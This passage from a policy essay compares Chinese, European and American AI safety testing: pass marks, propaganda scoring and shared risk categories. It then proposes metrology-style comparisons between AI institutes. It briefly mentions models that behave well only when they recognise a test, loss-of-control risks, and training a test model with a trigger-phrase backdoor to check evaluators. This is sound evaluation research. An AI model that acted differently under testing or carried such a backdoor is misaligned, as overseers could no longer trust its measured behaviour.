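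Chinese pass marks are a poor basis for comparison, even within China. Companies write their own questions, so one company's 95% may come from much easier questions than another's. Under the 2024 rules, companies can run the assessment themselves. A model can also pass by chance. On 300 questions, a model with a true refusal rate of 94% would reach the 95% mark about a quarter of the time. If the company tried three fresh samples and reported only the best, the model would pass about 60% of the time.

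### Europe's four risks

The European Union first considers how large the possible harm is. Companies can voluntarily follow its *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models.

That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

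- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other risks on this scale, including risks to freedom of expression and democratic processes. A model that spread government propaganda to millions of Europeans might pose such a risk, but one answer about Taiwan would not.

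Under Measure 4.1, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each developer defines its own measurable risk tiers, adds a safety margin and justifies its choices. There is no common pass mark, so two developers could set different limits for the same danger and both comply.

The Code is stricter about test quality and requires tests to have three properties. The cases in earlier sections show how a test can lack each one.

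- **Internal validity** means that the result is as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free of faults in method. Japan's first test of GLM-5.3 lacked it, because the model never called the scoring tool on most tasks.
- **External validity** means that the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test undermines this.
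- **Reproducibility** means that others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The joint test of July 2025 lacked it, because its models were unnamed.

Developers must also try at least as hard to bring out dangerous capabilities as the criminals they anticipate would. Their testers need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code considers 20 working days suitable for most tests. Developers must normally bring in independent evaluators. Broadly, China sets the pass marks and leaves the test questions to companies, while Europe regulates the quality of testing and lets companies set the pass marks.

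Under the Code, a developer can skip some of the work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The reference can be another company's model if the developer has all the information it would need to assess that model, including the parameters. An open-weight model could therefore be the reference, but its developer would first have to complete the European process, unless the model was on the market before the Code appeared.

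The AI Office's new powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains to Chinese readers that the rules also apply to Chinese and American companies that offer models in Europe. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission can learn a lot from such inquiries, but they don't produce scores that other countries can compare.

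### What the United States tests and what it requires

CAISI publishes comparisons between models rather than pass marks, and it cannot keep a model off the market. Its tests focus on national security, especially cyberattack and biology. NIST says CAISI's tasks also include assessing "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI, which explains why it tests models' political answers.

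Binding American rules come mainly from the states (Contreras, 2026, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or other serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. This list is close to the European one, and developers again set their own thresholds.

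### Counting Beijing's talking points

In September 2025 CAISI tested whether DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives by asking them what its report called "politically sensitive questions" (quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). A model's score is the average percentage of the CCP talking points listed for each question that its answers agree with. If a question had ten talking points, an answer that agreed with two would score 20%.

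CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models, as it did in its capability tests. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese. The American models agreed with 2–3%. NIST's announcement described the overall result as "four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives". That ratio fits V3.1's result in Chinese, but in English its rate was only about double that of the American models.

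The language gap was wider in CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking that November, which used more questions and added Spanish and Arabic. The model's answers matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in the other two languages. An English-only test would have missed most of the effect. The State Department also took part in this kind of testing, using a standard set of questions in Chinese and English, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*.

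A high score in Chinese does not prove that the developer censored the model. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. A study in Nature found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media enters AI training data and can influence answers about China. The American models CAISI tested partly control for this influence, because they presumably learned from some of the same Chinese text and still scored much lower than DeepSeek's models.

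Where a model is hosted also seems to affect its answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models and measured how far each one's answers differed from those of a comparison group. DeepSeek-R1 stood out, but a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Ticong, by contrast, infers that the censorship is part of the model because CAISI used downloaded copies. Both could be right if the model has some bias and DeepSeek's service adds more. The two tests also measure different things, so a model's answers could agree with a few talking points without standing out from the group's.

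The paper also tested models on 100 questions about sensitive American politics, and no model stood out. But its comparison group was mostly Western, so the test could not have detected a bias that Western models share. The paper acknowledges that a baseline of Eastern models might have produced different results. A Chinese institute could make the same objection to a test that counts only Beijing's talking points.

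CAISI's score has another weakness as a measure of censorship. A model that refuses a question agrees with no talking points, so it would presumably score zero, the same as a model that answers frankly. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by counting both propaganda and censorship as failures. In its ten-question test on Taiwan's sovereignty, all six Chinese models failed, and DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both Chinese and English. R1's reasoning included the instruction to "accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". The paper describes this as propaganda built into the model's reasoning, but it looks like compliance under the Chinese standard, which DeepSeek helped to draft.

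### How two models change places

A hypothetical test of 100 prompts shows how this disagreement affects a ranking. Chinese, European and American evaluators agree that a model should refuse 70 of the prompts, such as requests for help with fraud. They disagree about the other 30, which are political.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on the 70 shared prompts | 63 | 68 |
| Refusals on the 30 political prompts | 29 | 6 |
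| Score if a model should refuse all 100 | 92 | 74 |
| Score if it should answer the 30 political prompts | 64 | 92 |
| Refusal rate on the 70 shared prompts | 90% | 97% |

An institute that wants models to refuse all 100 prompts would rank X first, 92 to 74. An institute that wants the political prompts answered and the rest refused would rank Y first, 92 to 64. Y would get 68 points for correct refusals and 24 for answers, while X would get 63 and 1.

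Let *s* be the number of refusals on the shared prompts and *p* the number on the political ones. The two totals are

*s* + *p*  and  *s* + (30 − *p*).

Every extra refusal of a political prompt raises X's score under one rule and lowers it under the other. Testing X on 10,000 prompts in the same proportions would make both scores more precise, but they would still be 92% and 64%.

Publishing *s* and *p* separately solves the problem, because each reader can then apply their own rule. A single total isn't enough, since a score of 92 under the stricter rule could come from anywhere between 62 and 70 refusals on the shared prompts.

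Once the results are separated, more data helps again. Y leads by seven percentage points on the 70 shared prompts, but the margin of error on the difference is about ±8 points, so the lead could be luck. With 700 shared prompts, the margin would fall to about ±2.5 points, and the same lead would be convincing.

Under the real Chinese standard, the result on the 30 prompts would depend on what they asked, because the standard doesn't require models to refuse every political question. X refused 97% of these prompts and Y refused 20%. If they were calls to overthrow the state, which models must refuse at least 95% of the time, X would pass and Y would fail badly. If they were ordinary questions about China's political system, which models may refuse at most 5% of the time, both would fail. On the 70 shared prompts, Y would meet the Chinese mark of 95% and X would not.

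Institutes should therefore report these two kinds of political prompt separately and, for each, count how often the model refused, how often it gave the official position and how often it gave another answer. Chinese and American regulators could then use the same counts to reach opposite verdicts without repeating the test.

### Agreeing on the categories

Separate reporting only works if both sides put the same prompt in the same category, which requires a common vocabulary. The best-known attempt at one between China and the United States is a glossary by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, first published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. It gives parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The essay describes the glossary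 as more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terminology, but reports that there is no mechanism for bringing its definitions into NIST's standards.

Institutes need categories with example prompts and grading rules so that graders can decide whether a particular answer is harmful. A glossary isn't enough for this, though it can help negotiators notice that they mean different things by "loss of control".

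AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, comes closer. Its 12 hazard categories include violent crime, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons, the industry consortium that supplied 400 prompts for the February 2025 joint test, has extended the benchmark from English to French and, with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, to Chinese. Several of the categories match risks in the Chinese standard, so a shared test could also cover some everyday harms. However, AILuminate has no category for harm to a country's image, and the 31 Chinese risks do not specifically include weapons.

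The same label can still cover different content. China's discrimination category includes regional origin and occupation, which an American grader might not think to check. Copyright and defamation depend on local law, and translation can change a prompt's meaning. Institutes would need to test the categories on real answers before relying on them.

Language models cannot yet match categories reliably. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) used 15 categories from Japan's AI Safety Institute to compare UK AISI's research agenda with nine other policy documents, none of them Chinese. Five language models rated how similar the documents were in each category on a scale from 0 to 5. Three human experts rated two of the pairs and largely agreed with each other, but the models' ratings differed from theirs by between one and two points on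 average, enough to change a rating from "broadly consistent" to "limited consistency".

A more promising use of a language model is to grade the same answers under several written rules. Contreras did something similar, using his own company's software to test 20 models against ten policies with 25 prompts each. The average score was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, so an overall average would depend heavily on the mix of policies. Institutes could write the Chinese, European and American rules as separate policies and apply all of them to one set of transcripts. People would still need to check the grades, because the wording of a model's instructions affects how it grades.

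### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are the obvious candidates for a shared core. All three are on the European list and in California's law, and Concordia AI monitors them in China. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on red lines that included autonomous self-replication and AI-enabled weapons development, according to China Focus. Harmful manipulation, Europe's other listed risk, is a weaker candidate because governments would have to agree on which messages mislead people.

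Official Chinese support for this core is weaker than these examples suggest. In its 2024 document, TC260 urged companies to be careful about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and biological and chemical weapons. But it did not name any of these among the 31 risks that companies must test for. The 2025 standard kept the 31 risks and dropped the general section containing the warning. A request for a nerve agent recipe might come under terrorism or harm to health, but a company could meet the minimum question counts without including one.

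Chinese companies have also been slower to publish their own rules for these dangers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared eight developers against the European risk list. It named a safety framework for each of the five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Z.ai published a framework with Concordia AI a year later, a sign that this is changing.

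Governments that agree on a danger can still disagree about the threshold. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a difficult step in making a pathogen without AI, and 15% can do it with a certain model. One government might restrict any model that at least doubles the success rate, while another might restrict only models that raise it to 25%. Both could accept the measurement, but only the first would restrict this model. The European Code refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" but doesn't give a number.

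Governments may also disagree about the threat model, meaning who would cause the harm and how. If the same AI raised trained biologists' success rate only from 60% to 62%, a government worried about state laboratories would see little danger, while one worried about amateurs would focus on the threefold increase among novices. CAICT's and Shanghai AI Lab's cyber tests of July 2025 probably also assumed different threat models.

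The Code is more specific in its rules against the theft of unreleased models, where it describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Evaluators could describe the people who might misuse a model in the same way. Two institutes could then at least check whether they had tested for the same kind of people.

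Loss of control is the hardest of the three to compare. The European definition centres on people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, while TC260's 2024 warning was about abilities such as deception and self-replication. A model that can copy itself in a laboratory test may never try to in use, and one that can't could still resist instructions. NIST's summary of the September 2025 DeepSeek evaluation doesn't list a test for loss of control.

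Cyberattack is the best area in which to start sharing results, because institutes in several countries already use the same public tests and get fairly similar scores. They should exchange success rates for a stated attacker, set of tools and budget, without combining them into a verdict of "safe" or "dangerous". For biology, they could likewise exchange the success rates of novices and experts, with and without the model, while keeping the most dangerous questions private.

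## How national measurement institutes compare their results

If CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab exchanged success rates for the same cyberattack, each would still have to decide how far to trust the other's figure. National measurement institutes, the public laboratories that maintain their countries' standards for mass, length, voltage and other quantities, have an established way of deciding this. Institutes including NIST in the United States, the National Institute of Metrology (NIM) in China and PTB in Germany measure the same object, publish how far their results differ, and accept each other's certificates where the evidence supports it.

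### What the institutes recognise

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French initials) coordinates this work from Sèvres, near Paris. Regulators used to want measurements traceable to their own national institute, which became awkward as trade grew. BIPM (2015) gives this as one of three reasons for the Mutual Recognition Arrangement, along with the rise of laboratory accreditation and of regional measurement organisations. The directors of 38 national institutes signed the arrangement on 14 October 1999. By January 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021).

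The CIPM, the committee that supervises the BIPM, set out the arrangement's two parts in *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999). Under part one, the institutes recognise published figures for how closely their national standards agree. Under part two, they also recognise each other's calibration certificates, but only for the quantities and ranges listed in a public database. An institute can join part one without joining part two.

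Most of the evidence comes from key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same thing and publish how far they differ. Institutes offer too many measurements to compare them all, so specialist committees choose a few that test the main techniques in each field. Regional organisations can add supplementary comparisons where the key comparisons leave gaps.

Each institute also declares its capabilities, meaning the best measurements it normally offers customers and the uncertainty of each. It needs a quality system to back up these claims. An outside accreditation body can assess that system, or the institute can choose another way of assuring quality. Either way, the regional organisation reviews the claims, and a joint committee of the regions and the BIPM analyses them before they enter the database. Reviewers may ask to visit the laboratory.

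If an institute's result differs significantly from the reference value and nobody can resolve the difference, the database must include a note about it beside the institute's claims. The institute must then either withdraw the affected service or state a larger uncertainty for it. Anyone can see this happen, because the database lists each institute's name, result, uncertainty and deviation.

Only the main comparisons produce a reference value, and not every institute can take part in them. Other institutes join regional comparisons, which are linked to the main ones through institutes that take part in both. *Report on EUROMET key comparison of multiples and submultiples of the kilogram* describes a European comparison in which 11 laboratories measured five weights from 100 milligrams to 10 kilograms. The organisers linked the results to an earlier worldwide comparison. Regional results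 have the same status as the main ones, but the link adds uncertainty, especially if only one or two institutes provide it.

The arrangement isn't a treaty and creates no legal obligations. It covers the institutes that sign it but not necessarily the regulators in their countries, and an institute can leave with six months' notice. A government therefore gives up very little when its institute joins, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part in the same system. The drawback is that a Chinese regulator doesn't have to accept a NIST certificate just because NIM has recognised it. The signatories expected wider agreements on trade and regulation to build on the technical one.

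### From four results to one reference value

The usual reference for the calculation is *The evaluation of key comparison data* (Cox, 2002). The steps below follow a draft, *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data* (Bich, Cox and colleagues, 2002).

Suppose institute *i* reports a result *x*ᵢ with standard uncertainty *u*ᵢ. The reference value *y* is a weighted mean:

*y* = Σ(*x*ᵢ / *u*ᵢ²) / Σ(1 / *u*ᵢ²), with standard uncertainty *u*(*y*) = 1 / √Σ(1 / *u*ᵢ²).

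Precise results count for more, so an institute that halves its uncertainty gets four times the weight. The next step is to check whether the results agree as well as their stated uncertainties imply:

χ² = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*)² / *u*ᵢ².

This chi-squared value is large when institutes differ by much more than they said they should. The usual limit is the value that honest, independent results would exceed one time in twenty. If the results pass, each institute gets a degree of equivalence, which is its deviation from the reference value together with the 95% uncertainty of that deviation:

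*d*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *y*, with uncertainty 2√(*u*ᵢ² − *u*(*y*)²).

The minus sign is there because the institute's own result is part of the mean, so the two tend to move together.

Suppose four institutes, A, B, C and D, measure how often one fixed AI model refuses harmful requests. Their results and uncertainties are invented, but the uncertainties are about what chance alone would produce if A and B each asked 600 questions and C and D each asked 200 to 250.

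| Institute | Refusal rate | Standard uncertainty | Deviation from mean of all four | Deviation from mean of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.02 | −0.019 ± 0.032 | +0.001 ± 0.031 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.039 ± 0.032 | −0.019 ± 0.031 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.03 | +0.021 ± 0.055 | +0.041 ± 0.054 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.03 | +0.111 ± 0.055 | +0.131 ± 0.065 |

The weighted mean of all four is 0.639 and chi-squared is 18.9, far above the limit of 7.8. D contributes 13.6 of the 18.9. B also looks wrong in the fourth column, because D has pulled the mean away from it. An organiser who removed every institute that deviated too far would remove B as well.

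Bich and colleagues recommend investigating first. The institute running the comparison asks D to check for numerical errors but doesn't tell D whether its result is too high or too low, or by how much. If D finds no error, its result stands. This avoids the problem with Japan's test of GLM-5.3, where the testers knew which way their surprising score was wrong before they changed settings. After the participants see each other's results, nobody can change or remove a result unless all of them agree and there is a clear fault, such as damage to the object.

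If D agrees to withdraw from the calculation, the mean of the other three results is 0.619 and chi-squared is 2.8, below the limit of 6.0 for three institutes. D's deviation is now 0.131 ± 0.065. The formula for D uses a plus sign instead of a minus because D's result is no longer part of the mean. To keep claiming this kind of measurement, D would have to raise its standard uncertainty from 0.03 to about 0.064 and so tell customers that its refusal rates could be off by 13 points.

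The weighted mean gives more influence to an institute that claims a small uncertainty, whether or not the claim is justified. Filliben of NIST strongly opposed using it at a 2002 meeting of the BIPM's committee on acoustics, ultrasound and vibration (CCAUV), according to the minutes. Bich and colleagues offer the median as a fallback. In this example the median is about 0.64, close to the weighted mean that failed the test. If D had reported 0.95, the median would not have changed, but the weighted mean would have risen to 0.67.

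*Critical Assessment of Current Practice in the Analysis of Key Comparison Data* (Toman and Elster, 2013) suggests comparing institutes in pairs and looking for the largest group whose members all agree with each other. A, B and C agree within their uncertainties. D agrees with none of them, though its difference from C is only slightly larger than the uncertainty (0.09 ± 0.085). This gives the same answer as before, without anyone deciding what the true refusal rate is.

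Chemists have another option, which may suit AI better. CCQM's *Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence* (2013) includes methods that add the same extra variance to every result, on the assumption that all the participants have overlooked something. Here, adding a standard uncertainty of about 0.06 to each institute's result would bring chi-squared down to 3, its expected value. That is three times the uncertainty A and B originally stated. The reference value would be about 0.655 ± 0.066, a large uncertainty but a justified one if nobody knows why the results differ.

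### The kilogram, where precise institutes disagreed

Until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. It is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, so any institute with the right equipment can produce its own kilogram. Some use a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, and NIM uses a variant called a joule balance. Others calculate the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere from its volume and the spacing of its atoms.

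Before the change, eight measurements of the Planck constant had disagreed by as much as four standard uncertainties, according to *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026). The BIPM's committee on mass therefore asked the institutes not to pass on their own kilograms yet. They would use an agreed "consensus value" until regular key comparisons showed that their results matched better.

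Three comparisons have taken place so far. Each institute weighed one or two objects with its own equipment and sent them to the BIPM, which compared them all with its own weights. The table shows how far four institutes' results were from the reference value, in micrograms (billionths of a kilogram), with 95% uncertainties. The figures come from the reports on the 2019 and 2021 BIPM comparisons and, for 2024, from Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026), *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*.

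| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| NIST (United States) | +0.3 ± 51.9 | −0.6 ± 51.1 | −4.3 ± 23.6 |
| NIM (China) | −11.7 ± 89.9 | +17.2 ± 79.9 | −21.5 ± 57.2 |
| PTB (Germany) | −21.0 ± 20.9 | −31.1 ± 24.3 | −7.8 ± 24.1 |
| NRC (Canada) | +15.4 ± 18.1 | +19.0 ± 16.7 | +20.2 ± 19.8 |
| Chi-squared (limit) | 7.8 (12.6) | 8.9 (15.5) | 5.5 (16.9) |

The American and Chinese results agreed in each comparison. In 2024 they differed by 17 micrograms, with an uncertainty of about ±65 micrograms on the difference. France's institute, LNE, took part in the last two comparisons, and its results were also consistent with the reference value.

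All three comparisons passed the chi-squared test, although the 2019 figure isn't quite comparable with the others because it was calculated with smaller uncertainties. The formula above gives about 5.2 for that year. But the two most precise institutes, in Canada and Germany, disagreed by 50 micrograms in 2021, nearly three times the standard uncertainty of the difference. By 2024 the gap had narrowed to 28 micrograms. These two institutes together had 71% of the weight in the 2021 reference value, which the report calls problematic. The less precise institutes added little to chi-squared but raised its limit, so the overall test passed. Anyone comparing AI institutes should therefore publish the differences between pairs as well as an overall verdict.

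NIM sent two weights to the 2024 comparison, and its result for one of them, a steel cylinder, was inconsistent with its result for the other by 195 micrograms. NIM checked its figures and found no errors. The cylinder may have changed between NIM's main measurement and its first stability check, but no one could confirm this. NIM agreed to withdraw the cylinder, and the comparison used only the other weight. The report still includes the rejected result and an explanation, so readers can judge the decision.

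The institute from Chinese Taipei, the name under which Taiwan participates, also took part in 2024. The rules excluded its result from the reference value because Chinese Taipei is an associate, not a member. The institute still received a published deviation from that value, which included China's result. The Network could do the same for a Chinese AI institute without first deciding whether China should become a member.

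The consensus value is partly negotiated. The average of the three reference values is 14.9 micrograms below the mass unit that the BIPM maintains. Using that average would have moved the consensus value by 7.9 micrograms, but the committee limits each change to 5. It therefore set the new value at 12 micrograms below, and institutes have been expected to use it since 1 March 2026. The committee also gave it a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms, although the calculation alone gave 4.7. The consensus value is slightly worse than the best available estimate, but customers can rely on it not to change sharply every time an institute improves its equipment.

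Institutes can return to using their own kilograms when at least five experiments are precise enough, agree with the reference value and remain stable. The committee on mass reported in a BIPM document that the first two comparisons did not meet these conditions. Precision is no longer the main obstacle, since nine of the ten experiments in 2024 met the limit of 40 micrograms in a kilogram.

### An AI model as the object to measure

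An open-weight model is in some ways better suited to such a comparison than a metal weight. Each institute can check its copy by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file does. The copies don't wear out, whereas one of NIST's weights was scratched and lost 8.5 micrograms during the 2019 comparison. Every institute can also start on the same day.

However, the hash only proves that the institutes have the same parameters. They can still use different prompts or scaffolds, which changed the results for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The institutes could avoid these differences by sharing a package of the software, prompts, settings and grader, with a hash for the whole package. But matching scores would then prove little more than that the institutes can run the same program. Agreement on the kilogram is convincing because a balance and a silicon sphere work in completely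 different ways.

AI institutes would therefore need two rounds. In the first, every institute would run the same package, which would expose broken installations. In the second, each would use its own prompts, scaffold and grader to measure an agreed property, such as how often a model refuses to write working attack code. A disagreement that appeared only in the second round would come from the institutes' methods, and they could swap one component at a time to find which one caused it.

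A bigger problem is that a refusal rate has no unit. The kilogram institutes are all trying to measure a quantity fixed by the Planck constant, so their reference value estimates something independent of the comparison. A refusal rate of 0.62 depends on which requests the testers chose, and no physical constant determines the right selection, so the average of four institutes' answers only summarizes their opinions. The arrangement partly allows for this. It acknowledges that chemists sometimes struggle to relate results to international units, and in exceptional cases it lets institutes publish pairwise differences without a reference value.

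Uncertainties are also harder to state for AI. In the 2019 kilogram comparison, the BIPM listed everything that could make its weighings wrong. It allowed 10 micrograms for the link between the old metal kilogram and the Planck constant, 5 for calibrating its reference weight, 2 for moving that weight from air to vacuum, 2 for changes in the weight afterwards, and smaller amounts for other effects. It then took the square root of the sum of their squares, which gave a combined uncertainty of 11.6 micrograms.

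An AI institute could try the same, but its largest entries would be guesses. Rewording a grader's instructions, for example, shifted results by 24 points. If an institute considered every value in a range that wide equally likely, the standard uncertainty would be 0.24/√12, or about 0.07. Including that uncertainty in the results of A, B, C and D would lower chi-squared to 2.4. All four would then agree, but only because the institutes had stated larger uncertainties.

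The published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 could pass or fail the test depending on these estimates. The four main results range from 21.0 to 24.4 per cent. If each had CAISI's standard error of 0.9, chi-squared would be 11.3 and the results would fail, but they would pass if each had a standard error of 1.1. Even a pass would be hard to interpret, because CAISI helped to produce two of the four scores.

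Bich and colleagues' method assumes that the results are independent, but AI institutes often share benchmarks, software and graders. Suppose all four institutes in the example use the same grader, and it counts harmful answers that open with a warning as refusals. If this raises every score by 0.10, the reference value also rises by 0.10, and chi-squared and the deviations stay the same. The automatic grader in the Network's test of February 2025 made this kind of mistake more than any other.

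The kilogram institutes are not fully independent either. The institute in Chinese Taipei relied on PTB for the core volume and several other properties of its silicon sphere, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. But the balances provide a separate check. For refusals, the nearest equivalent might be to have people grade a sample of answers without seeing the automatic grades.

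A full key comparison would also be too slow to keep up with new models. Measurement institutes began measuring for the latest kilogram comparison in the autumn of 2024, and the resulting value came into force in March 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. AI institutes should therefore use comparisons to check each other's methods rather than to approve models. They could run one on an old open-weight model and use the results to support a published claim, such as "refusal rates of chat models in English and Chinese, ±8 points". Other institutes would then have a reason to trust next month's result on a new model, as long as it came from the same kind of test.

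Regional links could bring in institutes that don't want to join one large comparison. Suppose Singapore takes part in a Network comparison and comes out 0.01 above the reference value. In a separate comparison with Chinese laboratories, on another model, Shanghai's result is 0.06 higher than Singapore's. Shanghai, which has never worked with the Network, is then about 0.07 above the Network's reference value. With standard uncertainties of 0.015 for Singapore's deviation and 0.028 for the difference between the two institutes, the margin is about ±0.06. The calculation assumes that Singapore's error is the same for both models, so a second linking institute would make it much more reliable.

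### Proficiency tests and arbitrary units

Laboratories that test food, water or blood face a problem closer to that of AI institutes. Many of these laboratories take part in proficiency tests, for which ISO/IEC 17043 is the international standard. An organiser sends the same sample to all the laboratories and compares their results with an assigned value. The organiser often knows the right answer because it prepared the sample, for example by adding a measured amount of lead to clean water.

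A common score is

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / σ,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. Scores between −2 and 2 are satisfactory, while those beyond −3 or 3 call for action. If the assigned refusal rate is 0.62 and the organiser allows a σ of 0.05, C scores 0.8 and D scores 2.6, which is a warning. The laboratories' own claims about their uncertainty don't affect this score, so D can't improve it by admitting to a larger one. But someone has to choose σ, and an organiser who chose 0.10 would pass everyone.

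The organiser of an AI comparison could prepare samples too. The simplest would be a few hundred transcripts that several experts had graded, including difficult cases such as a warning followed by harmful instructions. Each institute would grade them in its usual way. Australia and Japan did something like this when both checked the same English transcripts in July 2025, but without an assigned value they couldn't tell whose figure was more accurate where they differed. To test the rest of an institute's set-up, the organiser could train a small model to have a known flaw, such as complying with any request that contains a certain phrase, and see which institutes find it.

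Proficiency tests usually keep the names of laboratories confidential, which encourages laboratories to take part and admit mistakes. Confidentiality would suit a first exercise between Chinese and American institutes. But a confidential test gives outsiders much less reason to trust any particular institute than a key comparison does, so the institutes would eventually have to publish their names.

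The World Health Organization (WHO) handles the lack of a natural unit differently. Laboratories often measure the strength of a vaccine or an antibody sample by its biological effect, but their methods differ and produce different raw numbers. WHO has one batch of material prepared, divides it into ampoules and assigns each ampoule an arbitrary number of International Units. For its first standard for antibodies against the COVID-19 virus, in December 2020, it chose 250 units per ampoule. Laboratories test their samples alongside this material and report their strength relative to it.

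A fixed open-weight model could serve the same purpose as the ampoule. Suppose institute A finds that the reference model refuses 62% of requests and a new model refuses 40%, while institute D finds 75% and 55%. Their scores for the new model differ by 15 percentage points, but at both institutes its odds of refusing are about 0.41 times the reference model's. The institutes therefore agree about how the new model compares with the reference model, even though D's test produces more refusals. Linking two IRT scales through a shared model relies on the same idea.

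Correcting results with a reference model only works if an institute's quirks affect the reference model and the tested model in the same way. Biologists have a similar problem when a method responds differently to the reference material and to real samples. The Japanese scaffold fault hurt GLM-5.3 far more than GLM-5.2, so using GLM-5.2 as the reference model would have corrected almost none of the error. As with IRT linking, several reference models would be safer than one.

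An arbitrary unit would let regulators in different countries discuss the same number, but they could not determine from the unit alone how much is safe. A vaccine regulator needs clinical evidence to decide how many units protect a patient, and an AI regulator would need evidence about real attacks to decide what refusal rate is high enough.

### Who wants metrology for AI

Researchers from China, the United States and Europe have called for more metrology, the science of measurement, in AI testing. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, includes a section on it. The contributors write that current tests generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They argue that better measurement would allow more reliable comparisons and smaller safety margins. The contributors included people from Shanghai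 AI Lab, Concordia AI, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and France's LNE, all in a personal capacity. Many Americans from universities and companies are also listed, but nobody from NIST is.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI evaluation makes little use of metrology and needs a formal theory before anyone can compare results properly. The institutes working on the kilogram found a workable value while their best experiments still disagreed, which suggests that this requirement is too strict. *Reality Check* (2025) makes a more practical case for metrology, as a way to include random and systematic errors in one stated uncertainty. It also recommends that evaluators study how people and organisations use AI, which no comparison of model scores would cover.

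*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises the harder objection that a benchmark score is two steps away from what people care about, because the benchmark turns an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts and then turns the answers into a score. Many of the harms also exist only in relation to competing values, as with the answers about Taiwan, and better measurement can't settle disputes over values.

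Governments have begun to pay for this work. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards, runs a new Centre for AI Measurement. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the centre aims to make AI tests more robust, repeatable and comparable. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030, according to Find a Tender (2026), the British government's procurement site.

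In China, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the National Development and Reform Commission issued a guideline on AI metrology in May 2026. CGTN (2026) lists its six areas, which include core technology, technical standards and measurement services. The guideline covers 14 fields, such as manufacturing, healthcare and transport. The Chinese news site Huanqiu describes the goal as making AI performance "measurable, comparable and traceable", and reports that the government plans national centres and standard reference datasets. Traceability will be the hardest of these goals, because it normally means an unbroken chain of calibrations back to a unit, and AI has no unit. *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (Tang, 2026) describes the guideline's targets as industrial bottlenecks, including opaque algorithms and data shortages. These accounts don't mention biological weapons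 or loss of control.

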